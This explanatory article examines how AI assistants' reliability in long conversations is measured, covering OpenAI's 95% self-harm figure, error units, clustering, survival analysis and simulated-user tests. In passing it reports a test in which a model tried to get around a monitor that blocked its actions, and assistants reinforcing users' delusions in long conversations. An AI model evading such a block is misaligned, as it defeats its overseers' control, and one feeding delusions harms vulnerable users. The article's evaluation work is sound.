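# Measuring the reliability of AI assistants in long conversations

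## What a reliability figure for long conversations claims

The companies that develop AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish figures for how often the assistants respond wrongly or unsafely. These figures are harder to interpret for long conversations, some of which go on for months, than for single questions, because a long conversation contains many responses and each one depends on what came before it.

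On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models had "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations". The estimate appears in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post about an update to ChatGPT's default model. It comes from the section on self-harm and suicide, so the errors it counts are unsafe responses rather than factual mistakes. OpenAI measured reliability on a new set of long test conversations, which it based on real-world scenarios and selected because a model was more likely to fail on them.

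A chart accompanies the statement. According to its caption, the users in these conversations ask for instructions for self-harm or suicide, and the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on 3 October is safer and stays safer as conversations get longer. In a news item for AIGazine, Eseandre Mordi described one line showing the August version's safety falling with conversation length and another showing the October version's safety staying near 100%.

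### Why the figure was wanted

Two months earlier, OpenAI had admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the company's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

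On the same day, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. It was the first lawsuit to accuse the company of wrongful death, according to the BBC's *Parents of teenager who took his own life sue OpenAI*. The trade news site PPC Land, reporting on the complaint, said Raine and ChatGPT exchanged more than 650 messages a day in his final weeks.

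OpenAI gave no number with its August admission, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the safeguards failed in one long conversation in ten or one in ten thousand, or whether a later model did any better. The October figure was OpenAI's first step towards answering these questions. In the October post, the company describes long conversations as a difficult setting that it had "mentioned before".

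### Turns, histories and graders

A turn is one message in a conversation. The user and the assistant alternate turns, starting with the user, and each of the assistant's turns is also called a response. The conversation history of a response is all the turns before it.

The language model inside an assistant keeps no memory of the conversation between responses, so each time the user sends a message, the software combines the whole history and the new message into one text, and the model computes its response from that text. The input for the fiftieth response therefore contains the forty-nine earlier exchanges, including everything the model wrote. Some products add more to the input. OpenAI announced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that ChatGPT can also receive short notes about safety-relevant moments in a user's earlier conversations.

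Because of this rereading, a long conversation can cause errors in two ways. The history can make a bad response more likely, especially if it already contains bad responses. OpenAI uses this effect in its tests. Its November 2025 documentation for GPT-5.1 describes the difficult test cases as typically very long conversations that contain undesired behaviour by older models in the earlier turns. The history can also change what the right response is. A question about medicine doses is ordinary by itself, but not after the user has written about wanting to die. A model that still treats it as ordinary has made an error, even though the history did not push it towards a bad response.

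Because the history is only text, a tester can also easily give the same finished history to any number of models and ask each for the next response.

Responses also vary at random. A model builds a response piece by piece, calculating a probability for each possible next piece and usually drawing one at random, weighted by those probabilities, so two runs on the same history can end differently. If a model fails on some history one time in twenty, a tester who runs it once will most likely see a safe response and learn very little. Measuring the error rate takes many runs or many conversations.

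A grader then decides which responses are errors. The grader can be a person but is more often another language model applying a written policy. Grading requires judgment, and when OpenAI had clinicians rate responses to users in distress, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

### What the post leaves out

Readers would expect to find the details of a test in the system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a new model. Alongside the October post, OpenAI published *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It compares the August and October versions of the model in thirteen categories of forbidden content, and adds tests with images, factual questions and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. It has no result for long conversations and does not include the 95% figure. Readers therefore have to rely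 on the post, whose text gives too little detail on several things they would need to know.

OpenAI reported no size or margin of error for its long-conversation test, although it reported "more than 1,000" conversations in each of its other difficult test sets and gave sample sizes for the clinicians' comparisons. The number of conversations matters quite a lot when the reliability figure is near 95%. If a model responds safely in 95 of 100 test conversations, the usual confidence interval for its underlying rate runs from about 89% to 98%. With 950 of 1,000, it runs from about 93.5% to 96%. The smaller test cannot distinguish a model that fails once in fifty conversations from one that fails once in nine. Even these intervals are too narrow if many of the test conversations are variations on a few scenarios, because they then amount to fewer independent cases.

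"Longer" conversations could mean thirty turns or several hundred. The chart evidently relates safety to length, but neither the post's text nor the addendum gives a number of turns or words. Real conversations can be very long. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes one woman's exchange with the assistant that ran to nearly 1,800 pages over months. A good result at fifty turns would be weak evidence about a conversation that long.

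The 95% could be a percentage of all responses, of conversations, or of final responses only. If it counts conversations, fewer than one in twenty contained an unsafe response. If it counts all responses, far more than one conversation in twenty could have contained an unsafe one, because each conversation offers many chances to fail. The third reading is probably the most likely. In that case, the model wrote a single response at the end of each fixed conversation history, and OpenAI counted how many of those responses were safe. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking contrasts its newer tests, in which a simulated user reacts to the model, with the assessment of "a single response within a fixed dialogue". The description of the GPT-5.1 tests also fits this reading, though neither document mentions the test set behind the 95%. If this reading is right, the figure doesn't measure how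 the October model would have behaved earlier in the same conversations, because an older model or a test author had written those turns.

**What counts as reliable.** OpenAI used two standards that October. The addendum's graders checked whether a response was "not unsafe", meaning that it contained nothing OpenAI's policies forbid. The post's other scores count responses that comply with the company's "desired behaviors". This standard is more demanding, since a curt refusal with no offer of help could pass the first check and fail the second. The post does not connect "reliability" to either standard. The German outlet heise online, in *ChatGPT*, made the reasonable guess that it means behaviour in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should act.

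The choice of standard can reverse a reader's impression. In November 2025, the advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists from Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm lab published *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The testers let symptoms of thirteen mental health conditions emerge gradually, the way teenagers tend to talk about them. The assistants did well in brief exchanges, but their performance "degraded dramatically" in longer ones. The testers also noted that responses to explicit talk of suicide had improved a great deal. These results and OpenAI's figure can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because a model can refuse nearly every request for self-harm instructions while missing the signs of psychosis or an eating disorder.

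OpenAI wrote that the models were "improving" in long conversations, but its post gives no earlier score for comparison. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, made a similar complaint about the statistics on users in distress in the same post. He argued in a New York Times essay, which also ran as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, that without historical comparisons nobody could see whether things had improved. Three former US regulators, writing for Georgetown Law (2025), objected that OpenAI had neither described in detail how it identified problematic exchanges nor committed to regular updates.

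In May 2026, OpenAI published an update on long conversations that was harder to interpret than the original. It reported that in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, "safe-response performance improved by 50%", again without giving a starting or final level. If the share of safe responses rose by half, it started at two thirds or lower, because it could not end above 100%. If it rose by fifty percentage points, it started at 50% or lower. If the share of unsafe responses halved, the starting level could have been almost anything. OpenAI's statement that the model had become "substantially more likely" to respond appropriately favours the first reading, which would mean the model had responded safely in at most two thirds of these test cases before the update. The 95% probably came from different, easier cases, so this result does not show that the 95% was wrong or that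 ChatGPT had got worse. That difference is also a good reason not to treat either number as a fixed property of the assistant.

### Difficult cases and ordinary ones

The largest gap is the lack of a result for ordinary conversations. OpenAI wrote in the October post that it had designed its tests so that models would not yet perform perfectly, and that the resulting error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Production traffic is developers' term for real conversations between users and a released assistant.

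Testing on difficult cases makes sense because serious situations make up a tiny part of live use. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A representative sample, drawn at random from live use, would include about five such messages in every 10,000, and the model would already handle most of those well. A difficult test set, made up of cases on which models have failed or are likely to fail, contains far more errors per conversation, which makes it much easier to see whether a new model does better than the old one. However, the resulting percentage depends on how hard the chosen cases are. In the same post, the October model scored 91% on another difficult set about self-harm and suicide. The higher figure for long conversations doesn't show that the model is safer in them than in other conversations.

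For live use, OpenAI reported only relative changes. It estimated that responses falling short of its standards had become 65% less frequent in conversations about self-harm and suicide, and it reported other reductions of up to 80%, but its post gives neither the rate before nor the rate after. A reduction of 80% leaves a fifth of the earlier failures, which is a fifth of all responses only if every response used to fail. If 100 responses in a million had failed before, 20 in a million would still fail. The reductions therefore don't support heise online's conclusion that more than 20% of responses still fell short.

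Early news reports of the 95% figure left out important context. heise online presented it as the reliability to expect in longer conversations. The Decoder, a news site about AI, mentioned that the conversations were "more challenging", but not that OpenAI had picked them because failure was likely. A reader of either report could easily conclude that one long conversation in twenty goes wrong, which is probably much too pessimistic for most users. But the conversations of someone in a crisis may closely resemble the test cases, and if they are longer and harder than any of those, 95% could be too optimistic.

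In its documentation for the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI still reports results on deliberately difficult conversations and cautions that the error rates do not represent average use. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison complained that an earlier system card in the series offered "vanishingly little detail" about what these tests contain beyond the names of the categories.

So a reader of a figure like this one needs to find out what the developer counted, in which cases, and what the result implies about ordinary use.

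## Errors per response, per conversation and per user

A reliability figure of 95% can mean that 95% of responses had no errors or that 95% of conversations had none. In a test with 20 responses per conversation, the second result is far better.

The simplest way to convert between error rates per response and per conversation is to assume that every response has the same probability p of being an error, whatever happens in the rest of the conversation. A conversation of n responses is then free of errors with probability (1 − p)^n and contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 5% of responses are errors, only about 36% of 20-response conversations are free of them. For 95% of these conversations to be free of errors, the error rate per response would have to be about 0.26%. A reliability of "95%" therefore implies almost 20 times as many errors per response if it refers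 to responses as it does if it refers to 20-response conversations.

Under the same assumption, the share of conversations without an error depends heavily on their length:

| What the 95% counts | 5 responses | 20 responses | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| Conversations of 20 responses | 99% | 95% | 77% |

An assistant can score worse on a conversation-level measure simply because the testers chose longer conversations. In response-level rates, such as OpenAI's shares of compliant responses, every response counts equally, so a conversation with 200 responses has ten times the influence of one with 20, unless the developer samples by conversation.

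Users have many conversations, so the share of users who receive at least one error over some period is higher still. If an assistant makes 10 errors per 100,000 responses and the errors are independent, a person who receives 20 responses a week has about a 10% chance of receiving at least one error in a year. At 20 responses a day, the chance is about 52%. The developer could truthfully call this assistant 99.99% reliable. Errors probably concentrate on certain users, because people return to the same subjects. Fewer people would then receive an error, but those who do would tend to receive several.

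### How errors cluster

The assumption that errors are independent can be badly wrong. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 responses in 100 equally long conversations contain an error, which is a response-level error rate of 5%. If every conversation has exactly one of these responses, no conversation is error-free. If all 100 are in the same five conversations, 95% of conversations are error-free. The formula's figure of 36% is just one possibility in between.

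Converting a conversation-level rate to a response-level rate is just as uncertain. If 95 of the 100 conversations are free of errors, the other five contain between 5 and 100 errors in total, so the response-level rate is between 0.25% and 5%. The formula gives 0.26%, which is near the bottom of that range.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports one set of errors both per message and per conversation, although a simulated user made them rather than an assistant. In its test, Thinkingbox, assistants carry out business tasks such as refunds and insurance claims while a language model plays the customer. Two other models flagged 6.3% of the simulated customer's follow-up messages as inventing something important or contradicting the known facts. Of the conversations with follow-up messages, 9.8% contained at least one flagged message. The two figures are close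 because these conversations had only about two follow-up messages on average. Both are probably too high, since human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked.

*EvoGenUI-Bench* (Peng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of independence, in which eight models built small web interfaces. In each of 150 tasks, a user asks for an interface and then for four successive revisions, each of which has to keep whatever the user still needs. A language model operates the result in a browser and grades it. A turn passes if the interface looks right, works, and matches what the model that built it wrote about it. An error here is therefore faulty software rather than an unsafe response.

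Peng and colleagues report four measures. Turn pass is the share of turns that pass. TP@5 is the share of conversations in which all five turns pass. Consecutive passed turns is the average number of turns passed before the first failure, from zero to five. Adjacent pass retention is the share of turns that pass among those that follow a passed turn. The table shows results for four of the models, and the TP@5 each would have had if its turns passed or failed independently.

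| Model | Turn pass | TP@5 | TP@5 if independent | Consecutive passed turns | Adjacent pass retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 37.3% | 23.4% | 2.81 | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.7% | 21.3% | 8.7% | 2.21 | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.7% | 4.7% | 1.2% | 1.02 | 57.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.6% | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.69 | 68.6% |

Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the eight models, passed three quarters of its turns but completed little more than a third of its conversations without a failure. All eight models still completed more conversations than they would have if failures on different turns were independent, so their failures clustered. Adjacent pass retention, the share of turns passed after a pass, also indicates clustering. It was 84% for Claude Opus 4.7, and if the model's pass rate was about the same at every turn, it passed only about half of the turns that followed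 a failure.

The choice of unit can change which model looks better. Gemini 3 Flash passed far more turns than Gemini 3.1 Pro but completed slightly fewer conversations. The difference in conversations is small enough to be chance, but the difference in turns is not.

Grading mistakes also accumulate over a conversation. A grader that wrongly fails 1% of good responses, independently each time, will report an error in 18% of flawless 20-response conversations. Peng and colleagues found that their automatic grader agreed with the majority of human graders on 87% of turns, so some of the failures in their conversations are probably grading mistakes.

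### Hard conversations and inherited errors

This clustering arises partly because some conversations are harder than others. Across the eight models, the average turn pass rate was 56% on tasks about presenting information and 25% on tasks where the interface had to read and change outside data. The test's rules also contribute, because when a model produced nothing that could run, the later turns that depended on it counted as failures although the model never attempted them. Such turns made up 11.5% of the total.

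Errors earlier in a conversation can also cause later ones, but this is difficult to establish from error counts alone. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that in models' step-by-step reasoning, 8.9% of steps that followed an error were themselves errors, against 3.1% of steps that followed a correct one. The same pattern would appear if some problems were harder than others, even if no error caused another.

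Experiments that change the conversation history are more convincing. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models kept working correctly for longer when they saw only the most recent turns, and therefore fewer of their own mistakes. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, had three fairly old models keep track of things like warehouse stock over 100 turns. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, although the questions did not get harder. When a correct summary of the current stock replaced the history, accuracy was more than 50 percentage points higher. But both changes also gave the models less text to read, so neither experiment shows how much of the gain came from removing the errors.

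Inherited errors make it unclear what a tester should count. If an assistant gets a total wrong in its second response and then uses it in the next ten, which are otherwise correct, a response-level count may record eleven errors from that one mistake, while a conversation-level count records one faulty conversation. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, inherited errors were the largest category of errors specific to long conversations. A response-level rate could therefore fall a lot if a model became better at detecting its earlier mistakes, even if it made new ones as often as before.

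### When the first error comes

None of these percentages shows when errors happen. An assistant that usually fails in its first response can have the same conversation-level error rate as one that usually fails in its twentieth. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study the time until death or relapse, can distinguish between the two.

The central quantity is the hazard, h(t). For conversations, it is the probability that the assistant makes its first error at turn t, given that it has made none before. (Here t numbers only the assistant's turns.) If 80 conversations reach their tenth response without an error and four of them go wrong there, the estimated hazard at turn 10 is 4/80, or 5%. The survival curve, S(t), is the share of conversations still free of errors after turn t. It follows directly from the hazards:

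S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

If the hazard is p at every turn, this reduces to (1 − p)^t, the formula for independent errors.

The method also uses conversations that end without an error. Statisticians call these censored, because nobody knows when the first error would have come. A censored conversation counts towards the hazard at every turn it reached and then drops out of the calculation. This works well when the tester fixes the length in advance, but it can mislead in live use, because a user who notices a conversation going badly may leave just before the first clear error.

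Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, applied the method to nine models. They asked each model factual questions, kept the conversations in which the first answer was right, and then sent up to eight follow-ups designed to make the model change its answer, for instance by appealing to experts or to emotion. They counted the first wrong answer as the event. Half of the conversations that their statistical models rated as high-risk had produced a wrong answer after about four rounds. The low-risk group reached that proportion only around the eighth and last round, if at all.

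Of the 140 conversations Li and colleagues held back for testing, 88 went wrong within eight rounds, on average in round 5.7. With a constant hazard, those 88 failures would have come at about round 3.9 on average, so the risk evidently rose as the pressure continued. Li and colleagues also found that an abrupt change between consecutive user messages sharply raised the hazard, while a large total change over the conversation appeared to lower it. I am less confident of the second finding, because a conversation that survives longer has more time to accumulate change.

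Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, found the opposite pattern in a game modelled on the Stanford marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, a model could wait for a larger reward at the end or take a small one, which ended the game and counted as failure. Across 84,540 runs with eight mostly small or older models, about 6% failed at the outset and about 18% in total. The hazard therefore averaged only about 0.7% per step after the start. The game is very different from an ordinary conversation, but it shows that a single total can leave out large differences in risk between steps.

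The hazard can fall in later turns even if the model does not become more reliable. Suppose half of all conversations have a constant hazard of 10% per turn and the other half have none. The overall hazard is 5% at turn 1 but only about 1.2% at turn 20, because most of the risky conversations have already failed and are no longer counted.

Survival curves also leave out everything after the first error. This suits dangerous responses, where even one may be unacceptable, but is less useful for mistakes that the user or the assistant soon corrects.

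### Succeeding every time

Because responses vary at random, an assistant may complete a task in one run and fail it in the next. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to measure this. It is the probability that all k runs of the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. Each run is a whole conversation with a simulated customer, and it succeeds if the company's database ends up in the right state and the customer gets the necessary information. The similarly named pass@k is much more lenient, since it requires only one success in k runs.

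To estimate pass^k for a task, testers run it n times, count the c successes, and calculate the fraction of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. This is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An assistant that succeeds in 19 of 20 runs has a pass^8 of 60% on that task.

In the original test, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs on retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had been equally difficult, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The actual figure was much higher because GPT-4o completed some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

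Current models show the same pattern. The Thinkingbox study by Li and colleagues ran 507 tasks 20 times each:

| Model | Success in a single run | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks failed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same success rate on single runs, but GPT-6 Astra had more than three times as many tasks that it passed on every run. It also had more tasks that it failed on every run. A company that can test its own tasks in advance would probably prefer GPT-6 Astra, because it could find out which tasks to give the model. Someone who can check the result and try again might do better with Kimi-K3, which solved 94% of the tasks at least once.

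The published pass^20 figures are 47.5% for Claude Opus 5, 46.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.6% for Kimi-K3. Most of the study's pass^20 figures are slightly higher than the share of tasks that a model passed every time, because the formula gives partial credit for tasks it passed nearly every time. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^3 by the single-run success rate to separate consistency from ability. Other researchers compare good and bad runs by percentile, using measures called aptitude and unreliability.

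Pass^k is the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed, so it does not describe one user's experience across different tasks. A pass^20 of 47.5% means that if 20 customers bring the same randomly chosen task, there is a 47.5% chance that all of them get the right result. If one customer brings 20 different tasks, each chosen at random, the chance that all of them succeed is far smaller, about one in 3,500 at 66.5% per task. Because k counts attempts rather than turns, pass^20 also does not measure reliability over a conversation of 20 responses.

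### How many independent responses a test contains

Clustering also widens the margin of error. A test with 100 conversations of 20 responses each yields 2,000 graded responses, but a second response from the same conversation adds less information than a response from a new conversation.

How much less depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, which here are conversations. It is 0 if errors fall on conversations purely by chance and 1 if every conversation is either entirely right or entirely wrong. With m responses per conversation, the variance of the measured error rate grows by a factor known as the design effect:

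design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 responses per conversation and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 2,000 responses therefore give as much information as 2,000 / 6.7, or about 300, independent ones. The confidence interval is wider by a factor of √6.7, or about 2.6. If 95% of the responses were correct, the interval runs from about 92.5% to 97.5%, compared with 94% to 96% if clustering is ignored.

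Making the conversations longer adds little information. With 200 responses in each of the 100 conversations and the same ρ, the test would contain 20,000 responses, equivalent to about 330 independent ones. If those 20,000 responses came from 1,000 conversations of 20 responses each, they would be equivalent to about 3,000.

The assumed ρ is realistic for at least some tests. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models answered each of 120 prompts five times, and ρ among the 20 answers to a prompt was 0.258. The 2,400 answers therefore gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one on a reading test with several questions about each passage. On another reading test, the correct standard error was only 10% larger, so testers need to measure the effect for each test.

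The same ρ also affects the conversion between units. The beta-binomial model is a common way to let the error probability vary between conversations. In this model, with an error rate of 5% per response and ρ = 0.3, about 75% of 20-response conversations have no errors. If errors were independent, the figure would be 36%.

Running the same conversation repeatedly reduces the error from randomness in the responses, but not the error from the choice of conversations. In an example by Miller with questions of evenly spread difficulty, a second run of each question cuts the variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Repeated grading can help even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one test, ten gradings of the same item by the same model gave less information than two independent gradings.

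When many test conversations are variations on a few scenarios, the relevant cluster is the scenario. The usual corrections for clustering are unreliable with few clusters, and *GYROval* (2026) cites a standard minimum of about 50.

### What a complete report would state

When a report leaves out the unit or the counts, readers often cannot reconstruct them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, an assistant released in 2023. For four of 328 test prompts, the model produced a response that graders considered more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a rate per prompt. For one of the four, about half of the responses Anthropic sampled had the problem, but the document does not give the total number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response.

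A complete report on long conversations would state whether it gives errors per response, per conversation or per user, and how many responses the conversations contain. It would also give the number of conversations, separate scenarios and runs of each scenario, with a confidence interval that allows for clustering. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also recommends recording the versions of the model, its instructions and its tools, because changing any of them can change the result.

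A report can state all this in a sentence or two, as in this example for an imaginary assistant with a response-level error rate of 5% and ρ = 0.3: "We ran 1,000 separate scenarios once each, producing 1,000 conversations of 20 responses. We found errors in 5.0% of responses (95% interval 4.2–5.8%) and at least one error in 25% of conversations (22–28%)."

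## How test conversations are written, simulated and graded

Two tests that define errors the same way and use the same number of conversations can still give very different error rates for the same model, because their conversations were created differently. In real use, the user and the assistant react to each other, and tests differ in how much of this they preserve.

| Design | Who writes the user's turns | Who writes the earlier responses | Responses a tester can grade |
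|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed history | A real user or a test author, in advance | Usually another model or a test author | Only the last |
| Scripted sequence | A test author, in advance | The tested model | All |
| Simulated conversation | A language model, during the test | The tested model | All |

### Fixed histories

In a fixed-history test, the model receives a finished conversation that ends with a user turn. It writes one response, which a grader judges.

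When the conversation history is fixed in advance, every model gets the same input, so no model can score higher because it got an easier user. Testers can also start at the hundredth turn without generating the previous ninety-nine. The histories can come from real conversations. One of the factuality tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used anonymised ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors.

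The main weakness is that the tested model did not write the earlier responses. In live use it would be continuing its own conversation, with whatever mistakes it had already made. The error rate at turn t is an average over all the histories that could come before it:

error rate at turn t = Σ P(h) × e(h)

P(h) is the probability that the conversation has history h by that point, and e(h) is the probability that the model's next response to h is an error. A fixed-history test can measure e(h) accurately for the histories it contains. But P(h) depends on which model wrote the earlier responses, and in the test a different model wrote them.

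Suppose that at turn 20, a model makes an error in 1% of its responses after a clean history and in 20% after a history that already contains a bad response. If it has written at least one bad response in 30% of its conversations by then, its error rate at that turn is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%. A test would instead measure 1% if a more careful model wrote the histories and none contained a bad response, or 20% if the tester chose only histories that contain one.

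When a careful model writes the conversation history, the test can miss errors that the tested model would have built up itself. For example, a model might agree a little more at every turn with a user's suspicion that the neighbours are spying on them, until it treats the suspicion as a fact. If a more sceptical model wrote the first thirty turns, the history contains none of these small steps. The tested model will probably continue in the same sceptical tone, so running the test more often does not help.

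The difficult histories in OpenAI's GPT-5.1 tests have the opposite bias because they contain bad behaviour by older models. They are useful for testing whether a model can recover from a bad start, but a newer model may rarely get into that position by itself.

A test built on an older model's mistakes can also make its successor look better than it is, because the successor may make different mistakes. In the test with user-flagged conversations, OpenAI therefore checks whether the new response repeats the flagged error and whether it contains any error at all.

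A tester can also write a fixed beginning and let the model continue freely. OpenAI does this in a test of AI agents, where each run starts just after a second model has blocked one of the agent's actions. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. A test of long conversations could use the same method, for example with thirty fixed turns followed by ten free ones. If the fixed turns included mistakes, the test would show whether the model recovers from them, but not how often it would have made them itself.

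### Scripted users

In a scripted sequence, the tester writes all of the user's messages beforehand and sends them one at a time. The tested model writes every response, and each response becomes part of the history for the next, so the model's mistakes can accumulate. The user's messages are the same for every model.

The test by Li, Krishnan and Padman is close to this design. Models received up to eight follow-ups pressing them to change a correct answer. A script works well here because a user who appeals to experts or to emotion doesn't need to respond to the details of the last answer.

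A script fails when the next message depends on what the assistant has written. Suppose a scripted user asks for a week-long fasting plan and then asks about the third day of it. If the assistant declined to write a plan and asked about eating disorders instead, the next message doesn't answer its question and refers to a plan that doesn't exist. From then on, the test measures how the model handles an incoherent conversation. This affects careful models most, since they are the most likely to refuse or ask questions. The direction of the effect is hard to tell, because the model may refuse again or may assume that it has already agreed to help.

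Test authors can write several versions of each user message and pick one based on the assistant's last response, but the number of versions grows quickly. With three possible replies to each response, a script would need 3⁹ = 19,683 versions of the tenth user message to cover every path.

People can play the user instead, as testers for Common Sense Media did when they let symptoms of mental illness emerge gradually. They can react to anything the assistant writes, but they are slow and expensive, and they can't repeat a conversation exactly for the next model.

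### Simulated users

In a simulated conversation, a second language model, the simulator, plays the user. The tester gives it a description of the person's situation, what they want, how they write, and what they will reveal only later. The simulator writes the first message and the tested model responds. The software then gives the simulator the description and the conversation so far, and the simulator writes the next message. This continues until the user has a reason to stop or the conversation reaches a set length.

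When a model plays the user, both models shape the whole conversation. The tested model's own errors can build up, and the user can answer its questions, get annoyed or change the subject. But different models no longer face the same test, because a model that calms the user early on will get easier messages later than one that feeds a delusion. This is realistic, but it adds random variation, so comparing two models takes more conversations than it would with fixed histories.

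Some descriptions of simulated users are elaborate. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) gave simulated patients thoughts and feelings that change during a therapy session, and used them to test six AI agents, including ChatGPT and Gemini, on alcohol use disorder. A patient with a fixed description may be just as hopeless after a good response as after a bad one. If the patient's thoughts and feelings can change, the test can show how responses affect the patient, but only in the ways its designers built in.

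In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published one of the largest tests of this kind. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 users in crisis and 77 model variants from eight developers. Language models graded the conversations for 14 behaviours, such as endorsing suicide or helping the user reach human support. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

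Transluce found almost no cases of recent models endorsing or facilitating suicide. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, for instance by helping with a farewell note or with fiction that seemed to be about the user's own death.

The test's 50,000 conversations average about 650 per model variant, or about four with each of the 157 simulated users. Because the conversations are clustered by user, the margin of error depends more on the number of users than on the number of conversations. The conversations contain just over a million messages in total, an average of about 20 each, including ten responses from the model. That is long compared with most tests, but very short compared with the months-long conversations that prompted much of the concern.

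Simulated users can be realistic or adversarial, and the difference affects what a score means. A realistic one is meant to behave as a person in that situation would, while an adversarial one is meant to make the model fail. Some testers also use the grader's verdicts to revise the simulated user's messages until the model fails. This is a good way to find possible failures, but it gives little idea of how often they will happen.

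### How closely simulated users resemble people

Language models may not be good at simulating users, because developers train most of them to be helpful assistants. Without further training, a simulated user may be too cooperative, articulate or quick to explain the problem. A real user may write only a few words, leave out the most important fact and then give up.

Simulators also make mistakes. In the Thinkingbox test, probably about 3% of the simulated customers' follow-up messages contained an invention or a contradiction. At that rate, if the mistakes are independent, roughly a quarter of conversations with ten such messages would contain at least one mistake. An assistant could fail a task because the simulated customer gave it a false order number.

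One way to make simulators more realistic is to train them against a second model. *Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to chatbots for mental health support. The second model, called a discriminator, learns to tell simulated users from real ones, and the simulator learns to produce users that the discriminator can't tell from real ones. Repeating the process removes the differences that the discriminator can detect. Zhu and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Slingshot AI, consider the ability to expose a chatbot's failures a key property of a simulator, in addition to realism.

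A simulator may write convincing messages and still make the test too easy, for instance by accepting the assistant's first piece of advice. Even a simulator that closely matches past users has learned only from their conversations with earlier assistants, and a new assistant may behave in ways those users never encountered.

The most direct check of simulated users would be to give them and real people the same situations, assign both groups at random to several assistants, and compare the error rates. Suppose assistant A makes errors in 4% of its responses to people and assistant B in 8%. If the rates with simulated users are 8% and 16%, the simulation ranks the assistants correctly but doubles their error rates. A developer could still use it to choose between the assistants, but not to tell users what error rate to expect. If the simulated rates are 8% for both, the developer couldn't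 use it for either purpose.

Researchers can run this experiment for shopping or technical support, but they can't ethically expose people in a suicidal crisis to assistants that may fail them, which is one reason Transluce gives for using simulation. It checked its simulators and graders with human labels, automated diagnostics and anonymised data from OpenAI and Anthropic about real mental health conversations. The data on real conversations can show whether simulated users write like real ones and raise similar subjects, but they are weaker evidence that simulated users would react like real ones to a particular bad response. Transluce also designed many of its 157 simulated users as difficult edge cases, so even a perfect simulation of them would not give the error rate for an average user.

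The assistant in a test can be unrealistic too. Most outside testers reach models through an API, the interface developers use to build their own software, rather than through the chatbot app. Transluce compared models in the API and the apps, with special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that they were not generally safer in the apps, apart from banners pointing to help. API results are therefore more informative about those apps than they might have been. But the apps no longer offer older models such as GPT-4o, so Transluce could not check how most people had experienced those models.

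### OpenAI's dynamic benchmarks

OpenAI's "dynamic benchmarks" use simulated users and cover mental health, emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT) and self-harm. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, the user simulations are "realistic, yet adversarial", and the conversations develop in response to the model's outputs. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas.

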